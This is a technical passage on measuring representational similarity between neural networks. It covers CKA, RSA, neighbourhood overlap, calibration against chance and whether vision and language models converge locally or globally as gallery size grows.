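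Distances within a cluster are at most 3 and distances between clusters are at least 7, so any threshold between 3 and 7 makes A, B and C identical. This is the right result if only cluster membership matters. But the threshold also removes both changes that the example was built to separate, so a perfect score after thresholding shows only that two representations match in what the thresholds keep.

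Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the transformed tables still contain enough information to identify a representation. In simulations, they took a layer from one neural network and tried to find the corresponding layer in other networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights. They also used functional MRI, which measures brain activity through blood flow, to try to match a visual area in one person with the same area in other people. The versions that emphasised topology were robust to noise and individual differences, and remained highly sensitive to what distinguishes one layer or brain area from another.

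This supports the view that identification can do without much of the detail in large and small distances. It is weaker evidence that neighbour relations contain something ordinary RSA misses, because the transformed table has no information beyond what is in the RDM. Lin and Kriegeskorte propose choosing the l and u that best recover the correct layer or area, but any improvement found this way needs to be confirmed on data not used to choose them.

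A Gaussian kernel has nearly the same effect as the two thresholds, l and u. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that Gaussian CKA equals a centred form of topological RSA in which the transformed distance is 2 − 2exp(−d²/2σ²). The transformed distance is flat near zero, rises around σ and levels off at 2, so it compresses differences among small distances and among large ones. A single parameter, σ, controls both ranges, whereas l and u can be set separately.

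The equivalence holds only when RSA studies centre their tables and compare them by cosine, which they usually don't do. Skipping the centring can inflate scores. Williams describes two arrangements of three points in a plane for which linear CKA is 0, but the cosine between the uncentred tables of squared distances is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for any two such arrangements.

Persistent homology also starts by gradually raising a hard threshold from the smallest distance to the largest, and records how clusters and loops change as the threshold rises.

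### Searching over every scale

Multiscale graph correlation avoids choosing a scale in advance. *Discovering and Deciphering Relationships Across Disparate Data Modalities* (2016) presents it as a test of whether two sets of measurements on the same items are related at all. It extends distance correlation, which compares two centred distance matrices, by doing the following:

1. Compute the distance matrix of each representation and centre it. Call the results A and B.
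2. For every pair of neighbourhood sizes k and l, keep only the entries of A for each point's k nearest neighbours and the entries of B for its l nearest neighbours.
3. Compute the correlation between the entries that remain.
4. Find the largest correlation, after smoothing across neighbouring values of k and l.
5. Re-pair the points at random many times, and repeat the whole search each time.

With G(i, j) and H(i, j) as the two masks, the correlation at one scale is

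c(k, l) = Σ A(i, j) B(i, j) G(i, j) H(i, j) / √[Σ A(i, j)² G(i, j) × Σ B(i, j)² H(i, j)]

This resembles CKNNA with separate masks, except that it uses centred distances and allows a different neighbourhood size in each space. Using different sizes helps when one representation spreads out a group of inputs that the other packs tightly. When k and l both include every point, the formula gives ordinary distance correlation.

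With 1,024 inputs, the search covers about a million combinations of k and l, and the highest of that many correlations will often be large by chance. Smoothing reduces this problem by ruling out isolated peaks. *Network Dependence Testing via Diffusion Maps and Distance-Based Correlations* (2017) describes the smoothing rule as taking the maximum within the largest connected region of significant correlations. The random re-pairings correct for the remaining bias because each one goes through the same search. The test therefore gives a single p-value, which needs no correction for the number of scales.

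The search seems to reduce sensitivity only slightly. According to *Community Correlations and Testing Independence Between Binary Graphs* (2019), multiscale graph correlation detects steadily rising or falling relationships almost as well as distance correlation does. In high-dimensional data, it is better at detecting relationships that change direction. But in one simulation in *Valid Two-Sample Graph Testing via Optimal Transport Procrustes and Multiscale Graph Correlation* (2019), as the networks being compared grew, the two methods gained power at the same rate.

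The larger problem in comparing neural networks is interpretation. Two networks trained on similar data are almost certain to be related at some scale, so a small p-value is little evidence of how similar they are. The maximum correlation also comes from whichever scale shows the most agreement, so one pair of networks could get its maximum from near neighbours and another from the broad layout, and the two values would not measure the same thing. The full grid of correlations over k and l is more useful than its maximum because it shows the scales at which the networks agree.

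## Chance agreement and the claim that models converge only locally

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and in different modalities are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only images and texts produced by the world. In reply, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only in their local neighbourhood relations. They start from the scores that unrelated representations get on each similarity measure.

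### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues derived their hypothesis for an idealised world in which images and descriptions both record every event without losing information. They considered contrastive learners, which learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't. Under their assumptions, the inner product of two events' representations equals the events' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If they occur together four times as often, it is log 4, or about 1.39, whether a network learned from pictures or text, so the two networks would agree on every distance.

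Their experiment tested a much weaker claim. It measured neighbourhood overlap at k = 10 between vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions mentioned earlier. At each layer, they represented an image by the vision model's class token (a summary vector) and a caption by the average of the language model's vectors over all the words. They compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

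Overlap rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, so their main evidence for convergence already came from a local measure.

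### Why unrelated representations score above zero

Suppose two unrelated representations each consist of n vectors with d independent random coordinates, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The sample covariance between a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other has mean 0 and variance 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up the squares of all d² covariances, which can't cancel out because squares are never negative. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected sum is d²/(n − 1).

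After dividing by the corresponding sums within each representation, the chance level of linear CKA is approximately

d / (d + n − 1)

The similarity score expected by chance is close to d/n when the width d is much smaller than the number of inputs n. With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.20 for a width of 256, 0.50 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Wider networks would therefore seem more similar even if they had nothing in common.

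Independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of two different vectors is close to zero compared with the inner product of either vector with itself. The Gram matrices of both representations therefore approach multiples of the identity matrix, and they match up to scale whichever inputs they describe.

Width also inflates the scores of representations that share a signal. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations built from a common signal and independent noise, whose CKA is ρ² when the number of inputs is unlimited. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, CKA approaches 1 for any ρ above zero.

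Real representations do not spread equally in all directions, so their width can greatly overstate their chance level. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all random re-pairings:

chance level of linear CKA = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions defined earlier. For two representations of 1,024 inputs with a width of 4,096 and independent coordinates, the chance level would be 0.80. It would fall to 0.05 if the variance were concentrated enough that D was 50 in both. The nine items lie on a line, so D is 1 and the chance level is 1/8. The CKA of 0.001 between A and C is therefore below chance.

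Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), dispute the explanation based on independent random numbers. That explanation predicts that the inner products between vectors for different inputs shrink as width increases, but they found no such shrinkage across 30 models. They propose that wider networks have room to place the directions for different features closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between features and makes the representations genuinely more alike.

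This objection applies more to the simple d/n formula than to Gröger and colleagues' correction, which shuffles each network's own vectors and assumes nothing about their distribution. Gröger and colleagues also tested two families of vision models and found that the correction grew with width at a fixed 1,024 images, with a correlation of 0.88. Chance agreement and real benefits of width may both raise raw scores.

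Neighbourhood overlap avoids the width problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), depends only on the neighbourhood size and the number of inputs.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768. The highest of many chance scores is usually above their average. If the scores for unrelated layers have mean μ and fluctuations of typical size σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

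μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. They confirmed the effect in simulations of unrelated networks, in which the highest CKA score rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128.

On their project page, Gröger and colleagues show how the two effects add up with 128 inputs. For networks with no relationship, width contributes 0.669 to CKA and the layer search contributes 0.156, for a total of 0.825. The example exaggerates the problem for their main experiment, which has eight times as many inputs, and the 0.156 is an upper limit calculated from a formula.

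The logarithm makes the search effect grow slowly. Going from 144 to 768 pairs raises √(log M) by only 16%. A wider search is also more likely to include layers with many effective dimensions, whose chance level is already high, and in real networks this may have a larger effect.

### Calibration by re-pairing

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level for each pair of networks directly:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, T.
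2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle in all its layers, so that photographs no longer match their captions.
3. Compute all the layer similarities again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Sort the original score together with the shuffled ones and find the value τ at the 95th percentile.
6. Rescale the original score:

calibrated score = max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ))

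With 500 shuffles, τ is the 476th smallest of the 501 scores. If T is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. Identical representations normally score 1, and any T at or below τ gives a calibrated score of 0. This method subtracts a high percentile of the chance scores, so unrelated networks get a positive score at most 5% of the time, whereas the adjusted overlap described earlier subtracts the average chance score.

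Step 3 repeats the whole search because the original score also came from a search. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation, as the simulations confirmed. The guarantee also requires that any input could equally well be paired with any other. If the inputs come in related groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups.

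The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of the 501 scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/501, or about 0.002.

### Which trends survived

In their main experiment, Gröger and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They used 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five, which gives 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

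| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Calibration weakened the trend in every global measure in the table and hardly changed it in the local ones. The same contrast appeared in a test with 1,024 videos and their descriptions. Calibrated CKA did not rise with the language model's capability, but overlap did when the video model was large enough.

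However, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were significantly more similar than chance at the 5% level, on both local and global measures. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but the experiment casts doubt on whether their global structure becomes more similar as language models improve.

That doubt is limited, because a correlation of 0.45 based on only 12 language models is too imprecise to rule out either a moderate trend or none. The correlation also varies with the choice of models. Across all 204 pairs, it fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues also computed the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA on centred data, but only for the 48 pairs that included the vision model DINOv2. On this subset the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

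These correlations also measure how consistently scores rise with capability, not how much they rise. A score that rises steadily but very little can still have a high correlation, which may be why raw CKA had a correlation of 0.86 here when Huh and colleagues had described its trend as very weak.

Gröger and colleagues say on the project page that their result applies to the models and datasets they studied, which does not exclude global convergence elsewhere. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, a news article from their university, EPFL, reports that the researchers behind the original hypothesis received the work positively. Koepke and colleagues raise a separate objection to the local trend. They found that nearest-neighbor overlap at a fixed k drops sharply when the gallery is much larger.

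### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum can itself remove a real trend. The highest score and the highest chance level may come from different pairs of layers. For example:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw CKA | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Chance level of the layers that produced it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold τ from the whole search | 0.05 | 0.15 |
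| Calibrated score | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The larger model has a higher raw score, and the layers that produced it have the same chance level as in the smaller model. But its calibrated score is lower, because another layer with many effective dimensions raised the threshold. Using the chance level of the layers that produced the raw score would have given the larger model a calibrated score of 0.31.

The threshold is still the right one for testing whether two networks are related at all, because a search over many layers could have found a high chance score in any of them. But the calibrated score is also used to measure how similar the networks are, and for that purpose the subtraction can be too large. Overlap does not have this problem, since its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. Calibration could therefore favour local measures even if global similarity were rising too.

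For the LLaMA-1 language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's features separately, without knowing which image belonged to which caption. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, so neither figure is precise. The trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign when they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. This is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, although the trend could still be weak.

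The result for unbiased CKA is harder to explain. This version estimates similarity without the usual upward bias, and Shi and colleagues prove that its average under random re-pairing is exactly zero for every pair of layers. Its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before calibration, so removing the width bias by formula left much of the trend in place. Calibration should have had little bias left to remove, yet it reduced the correlation to −0.01.

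The layer search seems to have too small an effect to account for the drop. With 1,024 inputs, unbiased CKA has a standard deviation of only 0.0014 under random re-pairing, according to the proof. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, the highest of 768 would average about 0.004. Subtracting that could remove the trend only if the differences between models were about as small. Rare large values could raise some thresholds further, but width bias can't be the whole explanation.

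### Sweeps over neighbourhood size and bandwidth

Gröger and colleagues varied the settings of two measures to find out how local the agreement is. Neighbourhood overlap remained well above chance after calibration at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100. The increase with capability was clearest at k = 10, and at k = 100 even the raw scores levelled off for larger models. But the correlation at k = 100 was still 0.79, and 100 neighbours is about a tenth of all the inputs, so the trend extends beyond each point's closest neighbours.

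Gaussian CKA was also tested with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5. At 0.1, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about zero and most pairs of models were not significantly similar. At 0.5, calibrated scores were positive and rose with capability at first, then levelled off and fell slightly. At 2 and 5, calibrated scores were positive but did not keep rising.

Gröger and colleagues concluded from the result at a kernel width of 0.1 that models agree on which points are neighbours but not on how far away those neighbours are. However, a kernel that narrow may not be able to measure those distances at all.

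The calculation depends on the length of the vectors. Gröger and colleagues follow the protocol of Huh and colleagues, which scales each vector to length one. The squared distance between two vectors with cosine c is then 2 − 2c, so their Gaussian similarity is

exp(−(1 − c) / σ²)

| Cosine between two inputs | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻³⁹ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
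| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.9996 |

In the 30 models that Bangachev and colleagues examined, the average absolute cosine between different inputs was mostly between 0.04 and 0.2. At σ = 0.1, such inputs have almost zero similarity. Even a close neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 has a similarity of 0.00005, so the kernel matrix is almost the identity matrix.

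Shuffling the inputs does not change an identity matrix, so the original and shuffled scores are the same, and the networks appear to agree no more than they would by chance, however similar their local distances are. In practice the matrix is not exactly the identity, but the few closest pairs of inputs account for nearly all of the difference between the original score and the shuffled ones. The test therefore depends little on the distances from a typical point to its ten nearest neighbours.

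Hidden layers can have higher cosines than the final embeddings in that comparison, so the kernel may have captured more neighbours in some layers. But the raw scores near 1 suggest that the matrices were close to the identity. Gröger and colleagues attribute these scores to the sharply peaked kernel. The conclusion would be similar if the bandwidth σ were a multiple of the median distance. With σ at a tenth of the median, two points at half the median distance would have a similarity of 0.000004.

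The wider bandwidths don't test local distances either. Vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so kernels with σ = 2 or 5 are at least as wide as the whole representation and, by Alvarez's result, should behave much like linear CKA. The only bandwidth in between is σ = 0.5, where the models did agree more than expected by chance.

A better test would leave out the diagonal and set the bandwidth from the distance to, for example, each point's tenth neighbour. It should also include a positive control, such as comparing a network with a copy whose representations are slightly noisy. If a measure can't detect that the local distances in the network and its copy agree, a score of zero for vision and language models is only weak evidence that their local distances differ.

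### Shared neighbours with different distances

There are better reasons to think that models share neighbours more than distances. You and colleagues' weighting of shared neighbours, described earlier, compares their distances directly, and agreement weakened as the tolerance fell. Shi and colleagues also prove that two training objectives can produce this pattern. In a simplified model, one contrastive objective leads to squared distances D and another to

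2(1 − exp(−D / 2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2.2. Both networks have learned the same relations between inputs, but CKA between them stays below 1 however much data they see.

In this example, though, all distances, including the largest, have the same order in each network. The networks share a global structure and differ only in the distance values, so the claim that models converge only locally would be wrong for them.

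RSA with rank correlation could help separate these possibilities in real networks, since it uses the order of all distances and averages zero under random re-pairing. Gröger and colleagues' project page lists RSA among the measures that width inflates, but in their paper's simulations, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width. The paper's table of trends does not include RSA.

Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation, which does predict a difference between near and far pairs. They model each representation as a weighted sum of directions for the input's attributes, such as "bridge" or "tourist attraction", plus noise. Inputs that share many attributes have a high inner product in any sufficiently accurate network, so accurate networks largely agree on near neighbours. When inputs share few attributes, their inner product depends more on noise and on interference between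 directions, which differ from network to network. The argument requires both noise and interference to be small.

### Whether global convergence implies local convergence

Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a weaker form of the Platonic one. They argue that global convergence implies local convergence because matching the full geometry preserves neighbourhoods. This is true if the match is exact, since identical distances give identical neighbour lists, but a high global similarity score does not guarantee similar neighbourhoods.

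Representations A and B of the nine items have a CKA of 0.99, but no item has the same nearest neighbour in both. Requiring a higher CKA would not guarantee shared nearest neighbours, because moving the clusters further apart brings CKA arbitrarily close to 1 without changing any item's nearest neighbour. If the clusters started at 0, 100 and 400 instead of 0, 10 and 40, CKA would be 0.9999 and overlap at k = 1 would still be zero.

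Shi and colleagues use a condition that does guarantee local agreement. A point keeps its k nearest neighbours if the gap between its k-th and next distances is more than twice the largest change in any of its distances. CKA does not measure this gap. In A, the three nearest neighbours of a1 are at distances 1, 3 and 10, and none of its distances changes by more than 2 in B, so any gap above 4 is large enough. The gap of 7 after the second neighbour guarantees that a1 keeps its two nearest neighbours, but the gap of 2 after the first is too small to guarantee that it keeps the same nearest neighbour.

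As networks improve, they could separate broad categories in increasingly similar ways but still differ in which images within a category they place closest together. CKA would then rise without any increase in nearest-neighbor overlap at small k. The Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore weaker than the Platonic one only if convergence means an exact match in the limit. Researchers measure partial agreement, so they need separate evidence for each hypothesis.

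## How sample density changes what counts as near

Huh et al. and Gröger et al. drew their conclusions about shared neighbours from 1,024 images and captions. Koepke et al. argue that a set this small contains few items that are closely alike, so even a short neighbour list has to include loose matches. When they enlarged the set to millions, most of the neighbour overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 disappeared.

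### The tenth neighbour in a larger gallery

The gallery is the set of points from which a query's neighbours are chosen. In the original protocol, the same 1,024 items are both the queries and the gallery. Koepke and colleagues kept those queries and enlarged the gallery, after removing duplicate images and captions.

In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues show the captions that a language model places closest to "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (a Dutch island). Among 1,024 captions, the closest include captions for a beach in Wales, an Alpine peak and a street in Vienna. Among a million, they include captions for a beach on the same island, a map of its national park and several other lighthouses.

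The average cosine similarity between queries and their neighbours shows the same change. The table also includes ImageNet photographs with 500-word captions, which Koepke and colleagues used in later experiments:

| Gallery | DINOv2, k = 1 | DINOv2, k = 10 | OpenLLaMA, k = 1 | OpenLLaMA, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.502 | 0.400 |
| 1 million Wikipedia pairs | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
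| ImageNet, 1 image per category | 0.823 | 0.763 | 0.928 | 0.904 |
| ImageNet, 49 images per category | 0.887 | 0.861 | 0.954 | 0.944 |

The similarities at k = 10 on the Wikipedia data correspond to distances between unit vectors that fall from about 0.75 to 0.47 for images and from 1.10 to 0.77 for captions.

By Shi and colleagues' rule, if the data vary smoothly along m dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour is roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/m), so it depends on k and n only through their ratio. In two dimensions, a gallery a thousand times larger would cut this distance by a factor of about 31. The reduction would be 37% in 15 dimensions and 29% in 20 dimensions, which is close to the changes in the table for images and captions.

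The ratio k/n is not enough to compare different datasets. The ImageNet gallery, which has one image from each of 1,000 categories, is about as large as the small Wikipedia gallery, but its images have closer neighbours. Its captions appear closer still, probably in part because the same model wrote them all in the same style.

Overlap also depends on whether the gallery contains other members of a query's group. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision models on ImageNet and found overlaps of 0.48 to 0.68 with one image per category, and 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty. With twenty, a query's ten nearest neighbors in each model can all come from its own category, so the models agree more. Adding data can therefore raise overlap as well as lower it.

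### From a thousand samples to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues measured how much the nearest-neighbor lists of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA overlap. At k = 10, the overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 samples and 0.008 with 15 million, which means a query's two lists of ten shared an average of 1.35 items in the smaller set and 0.08 in the larger one. At k = 1, overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The 15 million pairs came from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, so the final increase in sample size also changed the kind of data.

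Overlap stayed stable when k was 1% of the gallery, which is about 10 neighbours out of 1,024, 10,000 out of a million and 150,000 out of 15 million. With 1,024 samples, the smallest possible neighbourhood is a single neighbour, or about 0.1% of the gallery. The same fraction of a million samples is about 1,000 neighbours, so using only 10 tests a smaller scale than the original experiment could reach.

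Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to vision and language models finding better matches by different criteria. One query shows a Volvo S80 from behind. Among 1,024 captions, the language model's nearest match described a Holden, and among a million it described the same Volvo photographed from the front. A vision model may instead choose another car seen from the same angle, which is also a good match but doesn't count as agreement.

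Same-modality pairs of models kept much more of their overlap than vision-language pairs, whose overlap fell about fiftyfold at k = 1. As the gallery grew, the overlap at k = 1 between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and between two sizes of DINOv2 it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP, vision models trained with different methods, had less overlap, but no same-modality pair lost more than half of its overlap. A larger gallery therefore doesn't reduce overlap to near zero for every pair of models.

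Koepke and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- Choosing the best pair of layers again at each gallery size did not prevent the drop.
- Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions averaging 478 words raised overlap, but it still fell as the gallery grew.
- Larger models and models from other families showed the same pattern.
- So did comparisons of text with video and of text with audio, in galleries of up to 100,000 samples.

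The link between a language model's strength and its overlap with DINOv2 also depended on the scale. With 1,024 samples and k = 10, stronger language models had clearly higher overlap. With a million samples, the trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100. The missing trend at k = 10 is weaker evidence than the trend at k = n/100 because so few matches remain. At an overlap of 0.01, two models would share only about 100 neighbours across all 1,024 queries, and random variation of around 10% could hide a modest trend.

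Even on the original 1,024 samples, the trend does not clearly continue for newer language models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer ones. The line had some success when they measured model strength by text prediction or commonsense questions, but did worse than predicting the newer models' average when they used tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge or logic. Overlap with DINOv2 levelled off, including for recent models without instruction tuning.

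### Why overlap falls at a fixed k

A fixed amount of disagreement matters more as neighbours get closer. Suppose one representation places points at random on a line of length 1, and the other has the same points with random errors of typical size 0.001. With 1,000 points, a point's ten nearest neighbours lie within about 0.005 of it, so the errors change few of them. With a million points, they lie within 0.000005, and the errors scramble them almost completely:

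| Measure | 1,000 points | 1 million points |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, k = 10 | 0.9 | 0.003 |
| Overlap, k = n/100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

Two representations that agree to within a thousandth of their range can therefore have almost no neighbor overlap at k = 10. At k = n/100, the overlap stays stable as the sample grows if the added points come from the same source as the original ones. The nearest 1% of points then fill about the same region around a query in each representation, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the overlap between the two regions more precise.

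Shi and colleagues prove a more general result. A query point loses a neighbour when, in the second representation, that neighbour crosses the boundary between rank k and rank k + 1 and another point replaces it. If κ is the expected number of such crossings, the expected number of changed neighbours is within √(κ/2) of κ. The proof assumes that, given a query point's distances in the first representation, its distances to different points in the second are independent. In the example with 1,000 points, κ is about 1.1 out of ten neighbours.

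They conjecture three outcomes as the gallery grows without limit and k stays fixed. Overlap approaches 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale near each point. It approaches a value between 0 and 1 if they differ smoothly but stretch some directions more than others. It approaches 0 if one representation separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, as happens with the random errors in the example.

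Shi and colleagues then measured overlap at k = 10 on the photographs and captions of the COCO dataset, increasing the gallery from 256 to 16,384 images. Median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They summarised each pair of models by the exponent b in overlap ∝ n^b:

| Pair | Median exponent | Overlap left after a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different starting weights | −0.01 | 96% |
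| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision and language | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 1.6% |

Pairs of vision models also lost more than half of their overlap, so same-modality and cross-modal pairs differ only in degree, at least when the vision models come from different families.

At the same k/n, the median scores for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, while those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues rightly conclude that the drop Koepke and colleagues reported comes at least partly from the change of scale, though Koepke and colleagues also describe a smaller k/n as a finer scale. The change of scale does not explain why vision and language models lose overlap faster than two vision models do, which is probably because a vision model and a language model differ more in which items are close neighbours.

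### Several images for one caption

The standard comparison pairs each image with one caption. But many images can fit the same caption, and people can describe the same image in many ways. To test how this affects overlap, Koepke and colleagues used CycleReward, a dataset that includes 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real image.

As the number of images per caption rose from one to twelve, overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. As the number of captions per image rose, overlap also fell, from 0.110 to 0.008, while CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40.

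Much of this drop comes from how the score is calculated. When twelve images share a caption, the calculation keeps only one copy of that caption, so that identical texts can't fill the text list, and it excludes the query's own caption. But the other eleven images made from that caption remain in the gallery, and they are often the query image's nearest neighbours. If they fill all ten places on the image list, the overlap is zero, because the text list can contain only other captions. This would happen even if both models placed the same captions close together.

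The effect also appears in real data. In the Wikipedia collection, 7.1% of captions have more than one image and 24.6% of images have more than one caption. Koepke and colleagues selected 4,975 captions with five different images each, and 4,975 images with five different captions each. In both sets, overlap fell as they used more of the five images or captions. They treat this as a limitation of the measure, because it can't distinguish disagreement between models from a difference in how many items each modality has.

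### Keeping the radius fixed

Koepke and colleagues propose a version of overlap in which the number of neighbours varies but the distance that counts as near does not:

1. Choose a fixed set of about 1,000 queries and a reference size, such as 10.
2. In each representation, find the similarity between each query and its tenth nearest fellow query. This similarity is the query's threshold in that representation.
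3. Add more items to the gallery without changing the thresholds.
4. For each query, collect every gallery item at least as similar as the threshold, once in each representation.
5. If several items share a caption or an image, replace them with that shared source and count it once.
6. Divide the number of items or sources in both neighbourhoods by the number in either one, and average over the queries.

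Suppose a query's threshold includes 30 items in the image representation and 40 in the text representation, with 14 in both. The two neighbourhoods contain 56 different items, so the query's score is 14/56, or 0.25. Before any items are added, each neighbourhood contains exactly ten, and the score is the Jaccard overlap described earlier.

Setting k to n/100 gives every query the same number of neighbours. With a fixed radius, a query gains many neighbours when many items are added near it. The fixed-radius score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues added images or captions in CycleReward, and when they increased an ImageNet gallery from 1 to 49 images per category. Overlap at a fixed k fell in both cases.

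The radius comes from the small query set, so it is as loose as the neighbourhoods in the original experiment. A stable score shows that the two models still agree about these broad regions, but it is no evidence about closer neighbours. The radius version also makes agreement easier than the fixed-k version on data with several images per caption. It counts another image with the query's own caption as a match if that image is within the radius, while the fixed-k version excludes that caption from the text list.

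### Same-modality ceilings on ImageNet

A score between vision and language models is easier to interpret next to the scores of two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet, using captions written by Google's Gemini. After calibration, RSA was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Such scores are the ceilings behind the CKA and overall RSA shares given earlier, and the table adds RSA within each category:

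| Measure | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |
| RSA within each category | 77–85% |

For RSA between category averages, vision–language agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but organise fine detail differently. The RSA results only partly support this. If the modalities differed mainly in detail within categories, the within-category share should be the lowest, but it is well above the share for all images and close to the share for category averages. The low score over all images must come mainly from pairs in different categories, as in the experiment with the largest components. Comparing the shares requires some caution because each depends on its own ceiling. If vision models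 agree less with each other within categories, vision–language agreement there can be modest and still reach a high share of the ceiling.

They also tested whether the gap exists because captions leave out visual detail. Gemini described each image at seven lengths, from one sentence of fewer than 15 words to more than 1,000 words. Agreement between vision and language rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off, which for RSA was well below the ceiling. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82.

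Language models that read the same Gemini captions represented them consistently, with high agreement at every length. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how the two modalities organise information. The gap may also arise because the researchers represent each caption by the average of its word vectors. One additional detail barely changes that average in a long caption, so extra information may have little effect on the representation.

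The original Wikipedia captions were the only ones that noticeably lowered agreement between language models, to 0.75 for one pair from different families. Gröger and colleagues used these captions, so their results may understate how much vision and language models can agree.

### Whether the surviving agreement is only coarse

Koepke and colleagues dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that models converge locally, because the ten nearest of 1,024 samples form a coarse neighbourhood. They argue that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that vanished both reflect the same agreement about broad categories.

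Gröger and colleagues use "local" to mean the nearest points among those available, which fairly describes the top 1%, whereas Koepke and colleagues also require neighbours to be close in meaning. Gröger and colleagues tested only neighbourhoods containing between 1% and 10% of the inputs, so their results don't show whether models converge on finer distinctions.

However, the results from the larger galleries do not show that agreement stops at broad categories. If two models chose ten neighbours at random from a shared group of g items, their expected overlap would be 10/g. The overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 samples corresponds to a group of 74, or 7% of the gallery. If the models agreed on nothing finer, the group in a gallery of 15 million would still be 7%, or about 1.1 million items, and the overlap would be about 0.000009. The measured overlap is 0.008, which is almost 900 times higher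 and corresponds to a group of 1,250 items. Part of the difference may come from the switch to LAION, which probably has a smaller share of items related to the Wikipedia queries.

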